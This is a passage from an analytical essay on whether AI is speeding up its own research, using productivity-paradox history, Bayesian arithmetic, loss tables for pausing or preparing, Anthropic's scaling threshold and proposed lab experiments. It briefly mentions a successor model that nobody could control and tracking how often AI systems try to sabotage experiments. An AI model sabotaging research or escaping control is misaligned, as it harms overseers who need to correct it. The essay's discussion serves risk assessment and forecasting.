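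Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later worked out how a useful technology can appear to reduce productivity at first. Firms that adopt it have to retrain people and reorganize work. National accounts include the hours this takes but mostly leave out the know-how it produces. Measured productivity therefore falls while firms build the know-how and rises when they use it, so its graph over time is shaped like a J.

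Suppose 100 workers each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work instead, and each produces one unit of know-how a year. From the following year, each unit of know-how adds 0.3 units of goods a year.

| Year | Goods | Uncounted know-how | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
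| 2 | 93 | 10 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and rises by 14% in the third. If the know-how is counted, productivity never falls, and it rises by only about 3% in the third year. The official figures therefore understate growth at first and overstate it later.

If the know-how had turned out worthless, the workers would have made 90 units of goods in each of the first two years and 100 in the third. The first year looks the same in both cases, so an early fall in productivity has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't show whether the investment will pay off. Someone who uses the J-curve to defend a disappointing technology should therefore say when they expect productivity to rise.

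Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated the missing investment partly from stock prices, since investors pay for know-how that accountants leave out. They estimated that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure once they included know-how related to computers and software. If investors are too optimistic, this method counts their excess optimism as real capital, which is a serious concern during an AI boom.

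### Who changed their mind

Solow changed his conclusion after 13 years, telling the *New York Times* in 2000 that computers had now become visible in the productivity statistics. Oliner and Sichel changed theirs after six years. They used much the same method both times, so the change came from new data. Gordon took longer. By 2012 he accepted that computers and the internet had raised productivity in the late 1990s, but he considered the benefit brief and largely over.

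The productivity revival ruled out the strongest versions of two explanations. Redistribution alone would not have raised national productivity, and permanent mismanagement would not have allowed such long, strong growth. The lag explanation gained the most support, and Econlib (2007) quotes a book that describes long delays as the expert consensus. The size argument did at least as well, because it implied that an effect would soon be visible, and one appeared within a few years.

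Almost everyone eventually agreed that computers had raised productivity for about nine years, but they still disagreed about the long run and about why the gains had come so late or stopped so soon. In a review of Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*, Starr repeats Solow's remark and says that recent technology has not yet brought sustained gains in productivity. An optimist could reply that another lag had begun, while Gordon could say that the gains had run out.

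### American productivity in 2026

Output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest growth since 2020, but figures for single quarters are unreliable. The bureau first estimated 3.6%, and Quartz (2026) reported growth of only 0.3% for the first quarter. Productivity rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter. Since late 2019 it has risen 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but barely above the 2.2% average since 1947.

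The recent gains also have different sources from those of the 1990s. Li finds that output per hour has grown by 2.5% a year since the start of 2023, one percentage point faster than between 2005 and 2022. TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of that increase, and more investment and more intensive use of workers and machines explain most of the rest. The industries that use AI most don't generally contribute more to growth than they did before the pandemic, although professional services do.

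Economists who know these figures still interpret them differently. In *Remarks at the Hoover Institution Monetary Policy Conference 2026*, Chicago Fed president Goolsbee (2026) recalls having argued that the pickup looked related to technology and AI, and might last for several years. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), at the Federal Reserve Board, disagree about the cause. They conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small. Their point about timing is hard to answer, because a technology can't have caused gains that came before people used it. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

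In *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) interpret heavy AI investment and ordinary TFP growth as consistent with the early part of a J-curve. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) expects disappointing growth because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* finds no strong evidence of a new era yet, but notes that the signals were also mixed early in the 1990s revival. That similarity justifies patience, but it is weak evidence of a coming boom because signals are also mixed when no boom follows.

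Surveys of firms are no more conclusive. *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (高, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% of the executives had seen no measurable effect on employment or productivity in three years.

*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) interviews the economist Jason Furman, who thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019. That is about 0.08 points a year, close to Brynjolfsson's figure for computers in 1993. Even if all of the gain came after the start of 2023, it would be about 0.14 points a year, far too little to see in such noisy data. Furman expects growth of around 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov says that TFP has fallen in 2026 and that there has been no AI miracle.

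### Where the comparison fails

This disagreement about the economy has little bearing on the feedback claim. Suppose 10,000 AI researchers each produce ten times as much value as an average American worker, and AI then makes each of them ten times as productive. Their extra output would equal that of 900,000 average workers, or about 0.6% of a workforce of 160 million. The official figures would show even less, because national accounts mostly value a company's own research at what it costs. AI research could therefore speed up dramatically before the change was visible in national productivity.

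An economic boom wouldn't establish that AI research is speeding itself up either. The productivity revival of 1996 to 2004 came from firms making and using better computers, and it didn't require self-sustaining acceleration. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, distinguishes AI that helps produce goods from AI that helps produce ideas. The computer paradox was mainly about goods and services. Engineers did use computers to design better chips, but neither side's case depended on that feedback loop.

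The long lags may not carry over to AI laboratories. Electricity and computers had to spread through a whole economy of firms, many of which needed new buildings or procedures. A laboratory can give its researchers a new model the day training ends. The acceleration camp therefore has less reason to argue that gains will take decades to appear, and a few years without faster progress would be stronger evidence against its view than a few years without productivity gains were against computers. Progress could still follow a smaller J-curve if researchers spend months building systems for their agents instead of improving models.

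Economists in the 1990s also had better data for settling an argument. Gordon could take the same national accounts that Oliner and Sichel used, correct them for the boom and show which industries he thought had improved. Others could then check his correction against the next recession. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate for Anthropic in this way, because much of the evidence behind it is secret.

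## Whether beliefs converge before a decision is due

Solow took 13 years to change his mind about computers, and nobody had to act on the answer by a fixed date. Laboratories and governments may have much less time to decide what to do about AI that speeds up its own development. In spring 2026, Todd guessed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that existing trends alone would lead to something like an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two. Whether Alma and Gregor can agree by then depends on how much they learn from each new observation.

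### How fast evidence accumulates

Suppose that once a quarter they learn how many points a capabilities index has risen. The readings scatter around an average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average is higher by Δ if the feedback claim is true. If it is true, one reading has an expected log Bayes factor of

Δ² / 2σ²

When readings follow a bell curve, the log Bayes factor is the reading's squared distance from the wrong average minus its squared distance from the right one, all divided by 2σ². The first squared distance averages σ² + Δ² and the second averages σ², so the log Bayes factor averages Δ²/(2σ²). This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses, and it measures an observation's *diagnosticity*, or how strongly the observation separates them.

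Gregor needs a Bayes factor of about 100 to get from 1% to 50%, and the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. If the two averages differ by half a point and the noise is one point, each reading adds 0.125 to the logarithm, so he needs about 37 readings, or nine years of quarterly data. If the averages differ by two points, each reading adds 2, and he needs two or three readings.

After 37 of the weaker readings, Gregor would be at 50% and Alma at 99%, so they would still disagree. There would also be a 6% chance that the data as a whole favour the wrong side. Gregor would need 55 readings, or nearly 14 years, to reach 90%. For a single reading to bring him to 50%, the difference would have to be about three times the noise.

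Surprises of that size do happen. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had published new estimates less than three months before METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They calculate that METR's findings imply a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But they already leaned towards the acceleration camp, so their quick change of mind is weak evidence of how fast Gregor would change his.

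### Two worlds that look alike for two years

The fixed difference Δ is a simplification, because acceleration starts small and grows. Suppose that in the growth law AI does all the research, β is 1 (so r equals λ), and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. The third doubling then takes about 9 months if λ is 1.2 and about 16 months if λ is 0.8. These times match the earlier example because only the difference between λ and β matters.

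Gregor now gets a quarterly measurement of software quality with a typical error of half a doubling, or about 40%. The table shows the probability he assigns to the feedback claim if the claim is true and the evidence arrives at its expected rate.

| Month | Doublings so far, λ = 1.2 | Doublings so far, λ = 0.8 | Gregor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 24 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.3% |
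| 30 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3% |
| 36 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 29% |
| 39 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 82% |
| 42 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 99% |

The observer's belief barely changes over the first two years of data, then moves from doubt to near certainty in the next half year. This is the favourable case, because he knows the starting point exactly, considers only two values of r and has measurements whose errors are unrelated.

If the typical error is a whole doubling, he doesn't pass 50% until month 48. In those nine extra months, software becomes about 2.5 times as good. The error may well grow over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Since the formula depends on Δ divided by σ, observers learn no faster if the signal and its noise both double.

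Reporting takes time as well. METR (2026) completed its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, but they did not appear until 9 November. Anthropic's August risk report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR's public review of its section on automated research came out nearly four months after that date, on 5 November. In the accelerating case, software improves by about 25% in the first four months, but by 47% in the four months after month 39. A delay that hardly matters at the start therefore leaves out more progress later, when the evidence becomes clear.

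### Choosing the same action from different beliefs

Alma and Gregor don't have to agree on a probability if they agree on what to do. Suppose a government can carry on as before, prepare with measures such as better security and outside inspection, or pause frontier development. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Action | Loss if the feedback claim is true | Loss if it is false | Expected loss for Alma (50%) | Expected loss for Gregor (1%) |
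|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 10 |
| Prepare | 400 | 5 | 202.5 | 9 |
| Pause | 100 | 400 | 250 | 397 |

Both prefer to prepare. Given these losses, anyone who puts the probability of the feedback claim between 0.8% and 57% would too. That range includes the median expert (20%) and the median superforecaster (8%) in METR's August 2025 survey, if their answers about a tripling of pace can be treated as answers about the feedback claim.

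Now the laboratory from the first example reports faster progress on a fixed stock of chips, which triples everyone's odds. Alma and Gregor agreed on policy before this report, but now Alma, at 75%, wants to pause, while Gregor, at 3%, still wants only to prepare.

Their choices are just as sensitive to the losses. If the loss from needless preparation were 10 units instead of 5, Gregor, at 1%, would carry on. If other countries joined the pause, reducing the loss from a needless one from 400 to 100, pausing would become the best choice at 24%, and Alma would have wanted it from the start. Negotiators can therefore change what people are willing to do without changing anyone's view of AI.

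The loss if the claim is true is the hardest to estimate. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, starts from economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Society would then have only months to adjust. Someone who thinks institutions would cope might put this loss at 100 instead of 1,000, and could reject a pause even if they were 90% confident that the claim is true.

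### What waiting costs

Even at 75%, Alma might prepare now and pause only if she later learns that the claim is true. Pausing at once has an expected loss of 175 units. If the claim is true, a prompt pause means a loss of 100, and waiting is the better choice if a late pause means a loss of less than about 230. The loss could be far higher if the delay let someone steal a dangerous model or let a laboratory build a successor that nobody could control, and no later pause would undo it.

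A needless pause can do permanent damage too. Chips stand idle, patients wait longer for treatments, and a company that stops alone may never recover its position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone. By his account, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A company that stopped alone for a false alarm would therefore lose a great deal, which gives it a strong reason to doubt any alarm.

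Several participants therefore favour collective action. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's June essay on self-improvement as a call for AI arms control among many countries. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Yet Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was keeping its strongest model, Model 2, for internal use but was not slowing development broadly.

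In the accelerating case above, each month of delay uses up little progress in the first two years, but Gregor learns almost nothing in that time. He learns most after month 30, when each month of delay uses up more progress than the last. Preparation that takes 18 months must start by month 21 to be ready when he becomes convinced in month 39. At month 21 the expected evidence amounts to a Bayes factor of only 1.1, so anyone deciding whether to prepare has to rely almost entirely on their prior.

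### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Observers can avoid arguing about priors at the critical moment by agreeing in advance on a measurement that will trigger action. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safeguards as its models improve, includes such a threshold. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

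The threshold is meant to come well before the danger. In passages Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic worries most about a compounding loop that multiplies effective computing power by a thousand to ten billion within a year. It calls a doubled pace only a "potential early warning".

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that the speedup from AI was less than twofold, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the lower confidence to the difficulty of keeping internal benchmarks up to date with the models.

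METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its own review, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold.

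METR's criticism of the wording is fair. Its later estimate for Anthropic had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the figure of 1.97 was about as uncertain, there was a 46% chance that the true speedup was above 2. A figure of 2.03 would have raised that chance to 54%. Someone told only whether the estimate was above or below 2 would not have known that the two possibilities were almost equally likely.

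Anthropic's position then changed within days, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts. The company had warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it stated in its safety report on Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it declared the threshold met in a second amendment, citing expected future models and the overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

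### What a threshold fixed in advance achieves

Anthropic's determination doesn't settle the feedback claim, because it depends on what the company expects, and expectations depend on priors. Gregor could look at the same models and expect the pace to fall back. Including expected progress lets a company act before the danger arrives, but the decision then depends again on the disagreement that the number was supposed to bypass.

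The definition is also open to dispute. If AI causes 80% of the current acceleration, as METR guesses, then AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Anthropic is then below the threshold if AI must double the pace by itself, but has reached it if the pace must only double with AI as the main cause. Anthropic (2026) had already revised the wording in April because readers couldn't tell whether "doubling" referred to the progress of AI or to the productivity of researchers. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists another update to the threshold before August. Outsiders also can't compare laboratories by their thresholds alone. FutureSearch notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, but Google sets those thresholds itself.

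Even so, the fixed number was useful because it made Anthropic produce an estimate and gave METR a definite statement to check. It also made it harder for the company to argue, after seeing the result, that a doubled pace had never been worrying. Mowshowitz doubts that this constraint is strong. He expects a laboratory that crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it, though he also expects it to act on an obvious danger that its rules miss. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because a commitment they would abandon under pressure has little value.

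A better rule would state who bears the burden of proof. With the same uncertainty as before, a company that must act unless it is 90% sure the speedup is below 2 has to act once its estimate reaches about 1.6, while a company that may wait until it is 90% sure the speedup is above 2 can wait until its estimate reaches about 2.5. Where the burden falls matters far more than whether the August figure was 1.97 or 2.03, and people can decide it before they know the result.

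How much evidence a threshold should require depends on what crossing it triggers. The measures Anthropic planned to complete by this point include ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development and systematic checks of how its models behave. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to completing them all. These measures belong in the "prepare" row of the loss table, where a false alarm causes little loss and a 46% chance of having crossed the line is more than enough reason to act. A threshold that triggered a long pause would need stronger evidence, because a false alarm would cause a large loss.

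## Observations that would move both camps

An observation can settle the dispute only if both camps say beforehand roughly how probable each result is if the feedback claim is true and if it is false. Otherwise each camp can choose an interpretation after seeing the result. An agreed threshold can trigger action without these estimates, but it need not change anyone's view of AI.

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or an early plateau, and each side had ways to explain away contrary evidence. If models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one side can blame a lack of general intelligence and the other can blame poor software tools that will soon improve. Toner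 and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the dispute in advance. This is a fair description of most of the data people collect now, but some observations would be much harder to explain away.

### Two invented tests

Suppose an observation can come out as "yes" or "no". Write p for the probability of a "yes" if the feedback claim is true and q for its probability if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the observation's diagnosticity is

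p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Unlike the value of discrimination that forecasters used in 2023, this doesn't depend on anyone's prior.

If a leading laboratory cut its research staff next year, Alma and Gregor would change their minds in opposite directions. Alma thinks a strong feedback loop replaces researchers, so she gives a cut a 60% chance if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. Gregor thinks a strong loop makes each researcher more valuable, while a laboratory without one may run short of money, so he gives a cut a 20% chance if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. Using natural logarithms, the diagnosticity is 0.38 for Alma and 0.09 for Gregor, so both expect to learn something. But a cut would raise her probability from 50% to 75% and lower his from 1% to 0.5%.

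Both interpretations are reasonable. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) treat falling staff numbers as a possible sign of automation, but they also expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete.

Suppose a laboratory keeps its research staff and chips fixed for a year, and an outside auditor checks whether its software improved faster in the second half than in the first. Alma and Gregor both give a "yes" an 80% chance if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. The diagnosticity is 1.36 for both. A "yes" has a Bayes factor of 8, which raises Alma's probability to 89% and Gregor's to 7.5%. They still disagree widely, but if the claim is true, three or four independent tests like this should bring Gregor's probability to about 50%.

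The 80% is on the high side, because the two halves of the year would look almost the same if r were only just above 1. Laboratories are also unlikely to keep their staff and chips constant for a year, so realistic tests have to be less direct.

### When experts may be bluffing

Agreed probabilities are useful only if people state them honestly, and someone with a salary or reputation at stake may say whatever is hardest to refute. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) asked when data can expose such a person. In their model, an expert, Bob, announces probabilities for an endless sequence of zeros and ones, which could record whether a laboratory reports faster progress each quarter. Before he does, a tester, Alice, announces which data would make her reject each opinion he might give. Her test must be fair, meaning that an honest expert believes he has,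 say, a 95% chance of passing.

If Bob is honest, Alice can test any opinion by picking something it makes very unlikely and rejecting the opinion if that happens. If he may be bluffing, whether she can test him depends on which opinions she allows. When she allows every opinion that Savage's theory of probability permits, Bob can pass any fair test with a probability of almost 95%, whatever the data turn out to be, by choosing his opinion at random in the right way, even if he knows nothing. The proof treats the test as a game against Nature. If Bob knew which process Nature had chosen, he could announce it and pass. A theorem about such games shows that a single random strategy does about as well against every process.

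Alice can do better if she allows only opinions with the *Blackwell–Dubins property*, meaning they merge with every opinion compatible with them. The probabilities used in ordinary statistics all have this property. Savage's theory also allows probabilities for which the chances of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities needn't add up to the chance that one of them is true.

With the restriction, Alice can design a fair test that can catch any bluffer. For example, she chooses the pattern "faster progress every quarter". She rejects an opinion once the pattern has lasted so long that, under that opinion, the chance of such a run was less than 5%. An opinion that each quarter independently has a 50% chance of faster progress fails after five such quarters, and one that puts the chance at 90% fails after 29. A bluffer who chooses randomly between these two opinions is certain to fail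 if the pattern lasts 29 quarters.

But one exact pattern would have to last 29 quarters, which is more than seven years. The theorem shows that some data would expose a bluffer, but such data may be unlikely. Requiring Bob to state probabilities matters more in practice. Someone who says that acceleration will come "once the bottlenecks clear" has given no probability for any quarter, so no data can count against them.

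### Measuring feedback instead of speed

The test must also distinguish self-amplifying feedback from fast progress. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models the loop with a ratio much like r, but counts only the gains that survive review, testing and deployment into the next model. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback.

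A trial showing that AI doubles a team's output measures only the speedup from today's model, not how much more a better model would add or how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

A trial at one laboratory could still miss part of the loop, because laboratories learn from each other. Suppose Burtsev's ratio is 0.7 inside each of two laboratories, and each gets a further 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither laboratory's loop would sustain itself alone, but the two together would, because their combined ratio is 1.1.

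### Giving teams different models

The most direct test would randomly give some research teams a newer model than others and measure how much the extra capability adds to their research. Cunningham and colleagues call for such a trial. If the newer model were five ECI points ahead, it would have to double research effort to reach their threshold of 15% per point. At the past average of 9% per point, it would raise effort by about 54%. The acceleration camp should therefore expect effort to roughly double or more, and the gradual camp should expect it to rise by about half or less.

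The main difficulty is noise. If similar teams' output typically varies by a factor of two, the expected Bayes factor for one of these gains over the other is only about 2 with 20 teams using each model, and about 19 with 80. Few organisations have 160 research teams, but a large laboratory could have each team alternate between the models. Teams with the older model might still benefit from code that others wrote with the newer one, which would make the measured gain too small. The camps would also have to agree on the threshold first, because it falls to about 7% if software progress is tenfold a year.

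### More AI labour on the same chips

Another trial would give some teams far more AI labour while keeping their chips for experiments fixed. The table shows how much research effort would rise under the earlier formula, with equal weights on labour and chips. A lower ρ (rho) means labour is a worse substitute for chips.

| Increase in AI labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
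| 100-fold | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit |

The article *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the case where the substitution parameter between compute and research labor is −0.2. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

The gradual camp should expect results like those in the column for −1, where a hundredfold increase helps little more than a tenfold one, while the acceleration camp should expect effort to keep rising. A small increase in labour can't distinguish between the less extreme possibilities. With 20 teams in each group and the same noise as before, a tenfold increase gives an expected Bayes factor of only 1.2 between −0.2 and 0, while a hundredfold increase gives about 15.

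Such a trial must count the chips that run the agents separately from the chips that run experiments. It must also last long enough for teams to adapt. Forethought argues that software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating on fixed hardware, partly because better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. A trial of a few weeks would be too short to show this.

Laboratories are best placed to run the full version, but outside researchers could run a smaller one on small models. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Answers of 10%, 20% and 100% would suggest that neither input is much use without the other. The survey could take a week, but its results would depend on managers' guesses.

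### Taking AI away

A laboratory could also randomly assign whole teams to work without AI for three months, then count how many improvements it later adopts from each team. Staff could not keep their most AI-dependent tasks out of the trial, as developers in METR's study did. If AI triples output and 5% of teams work without it, the laboratory loses about 3% of that quarter's research.

Both camps expect AI to help, so one such trial would be good evidence about the tool claim but weak evidence about the feedback claim. Repeating the trial with several generations of models would make it much more informative, because the results would show how quickly the gain was growing. Teams without AI would still use tools that other teams had built with it, so each trial would probably understate the gain.

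### Varying chips, scale and data

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that we have already learned most of what we can from theory and existing statistics. Their figures for OpenAI imply an r of about 0.96. But if the number of chips stays fixed and chips matter as much as spending on them suggests, the relevant value is only a third of that, about 0.32.

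One proposed experiment would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets to find out how much chips matter. The acceleration camp should expect researchers with a tenth of the chips to find nearly as many improvements, while the gradual camp should expect them to find far fewer. Universities or a private funder could run the experiment. Differences in skill would add noise, and researchers with few chips could borrow ideas that others had found with many.

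An improvement that works in a small training run must also work in a large one. Whitfill and Wu found that labour and chips could substitute for each other if experiments can stay small, but are strong complements if experiments must be nearly as large as the leading training runs. Ho and Whitfill therefore also want experiments that test improvements in training runs of several sizes.

How much an improvement helps can depend heavily on the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the computing power. The gains from other improvements may shrink or disappear as runs get bigger. Outsiders can look for such trends, but only someone with enough chips to train a leading model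 can check whether they continue to that scale.

Another proposal is to measure how much past progress came from better training data, by training old designs on new data and new designs on old data. Ho and Whitfill say that an explosion could be less likely if data accounts for a large share of the progress, but that AI might learn to improve data too. The camps could easily accept the result and still disagree about what it means.

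### Figures that laboratories could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation in AI research. Several, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments, are about human oversight. The table shows five relevant to acceleration.

| Measure | What the acceleration camp would expect | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | It falls faster each year | Bigger training runs or better data |
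| Researchers' time | More time goes to directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Number of AI researchers | It eventually falls | Funding problems or a change of strategy |
| Share of computing power used by the laboratory's own AI agents | It rises | Weaker demand from customers |
| Chips' share of research spending | It rises | Bigger training runs, dearer chips or waste |

The gradual camp could also expect most of these changes, so observing them would do little to show which camp is right. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That increase alone does not settle the question, because the share could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

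Chan and colleagues also warn that automating the last human task, such as choosing the direction of research, could cause a sudden acceleration but would barely change the measures.

The figures that Cunningham and colleagues request bear more directly on the dispute. In their model, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines staff, chips for experiments and the computing power that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Outsiders lack good estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending to run AI researchers.

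The value of r depends heavily on the missing figure, which is the share of research spending that goes to computing power for running AI researchers. Suppose that software efficiency, staff and chips for experiments all triple in a year, while the computing power for AI researchers grows a hundredfold. Then r is 0.86 if that power takes 5% of research spending, but 0.61 if it takes 20%. The formula assumes steady growth and sensible spending, so it is less reliable if progress suddenly speeds up. Even so, both camps would be arguing about the same calculation.

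Laboratories hold nearly all of these figures and have reasons not to share them. Spending on chips reveals a laboratory's strategy, and a laboratory might understate automation because it fears regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that laboratories report confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals, and that independent groups check the reports. Outsiders can already estimate some figures, such as staff numbers, from public sources.

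### Which tests to run first

The ranking below is a rough judgement, since the two camps haven't stated probabilities for any of these tests.

| Test | Diagnosticity for the feedback claim | Cost | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models assigned at random | High with enough teams | High | 6–12 months |
| A hundred times the AI labour on fixed chips | High | High | About a year |
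| Audited figures for calculating r | Medium | Low | A few months |
| Random computing budgets | Medium | Medium | 6–12 months |
| Improvements tested at several sizes | Medium | Medium, but very high at frontier scale | Under a year for small runs |
| Progress separated into data and algorithms | Low | Medium | Under a year |
| Teams denied AI once | Low | Medium | About 6 months |
| Measures of automation | Low | Low | Every quarter |

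The audited figures should come first because laboratories already have most of them. Meanwhile, a laboratory could start the trial of newer and older models and report within a year. Outside researchers could finish the tests of computing budgets and small training runs in that time without a laboratory's help. A test at frontier scale would probably take longer, and a laboratory would have to give up chips it could use for its next model.

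### Registering predictions together

Both camps should publish their predictions before any of these tests begins. In a 2025 pilot study, METR collected forecasts of how AI would affect the pace of research, but it also noted significant disagreement about how to interpret measurements of AI's research abilities. Forecasts alone don't resolve that disagreement. In May 2026, for instance, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. People can check this prediction, but r could still be below 1 even if it comes true.

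Each camp therefore needs to register how probable every result is under both hypotheses. For the trial with models five points apart, Alma might say that a gain above double has a 60% chance if the feedback claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Gregor might say 60% and 20%. The Bayes factor for such a gain would be 6 for her and 3 for him. They would still disagree about how strongly the gain supported the claim, but neither could later call it irrelevant or say that it counted against the claim.

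People who expect very rapid AI progress and people who expect slower change have already set out what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides accept that there is an important gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness, but they disagree about its size. A trial can measure that gap, so its size is a much better starting point than the question of whether benchmarks matter.

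The two camps could also design the trials together. The acceleration camp could choose the conditions in which AI should help most, and the gradual camp could choose the outcome, such as improvements the laboratory actually adopts. Both could list in advance every reason they might give for dismissing the result. If Gregor thinks a gain might disappear in larger training runs, the trial should include some.

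An outside group should also register every trial before it starts. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of returning a "yes" if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If a laboratory secretly ran five independent versions of the test and published only a success, it would have a 41% chance of getting at least one "yes" even if the claim were false. The published "yes" would have a Bayes factor of 2.4 instead of 8, but readers who didn't know about the other four trials would still multiply their odds by 8.
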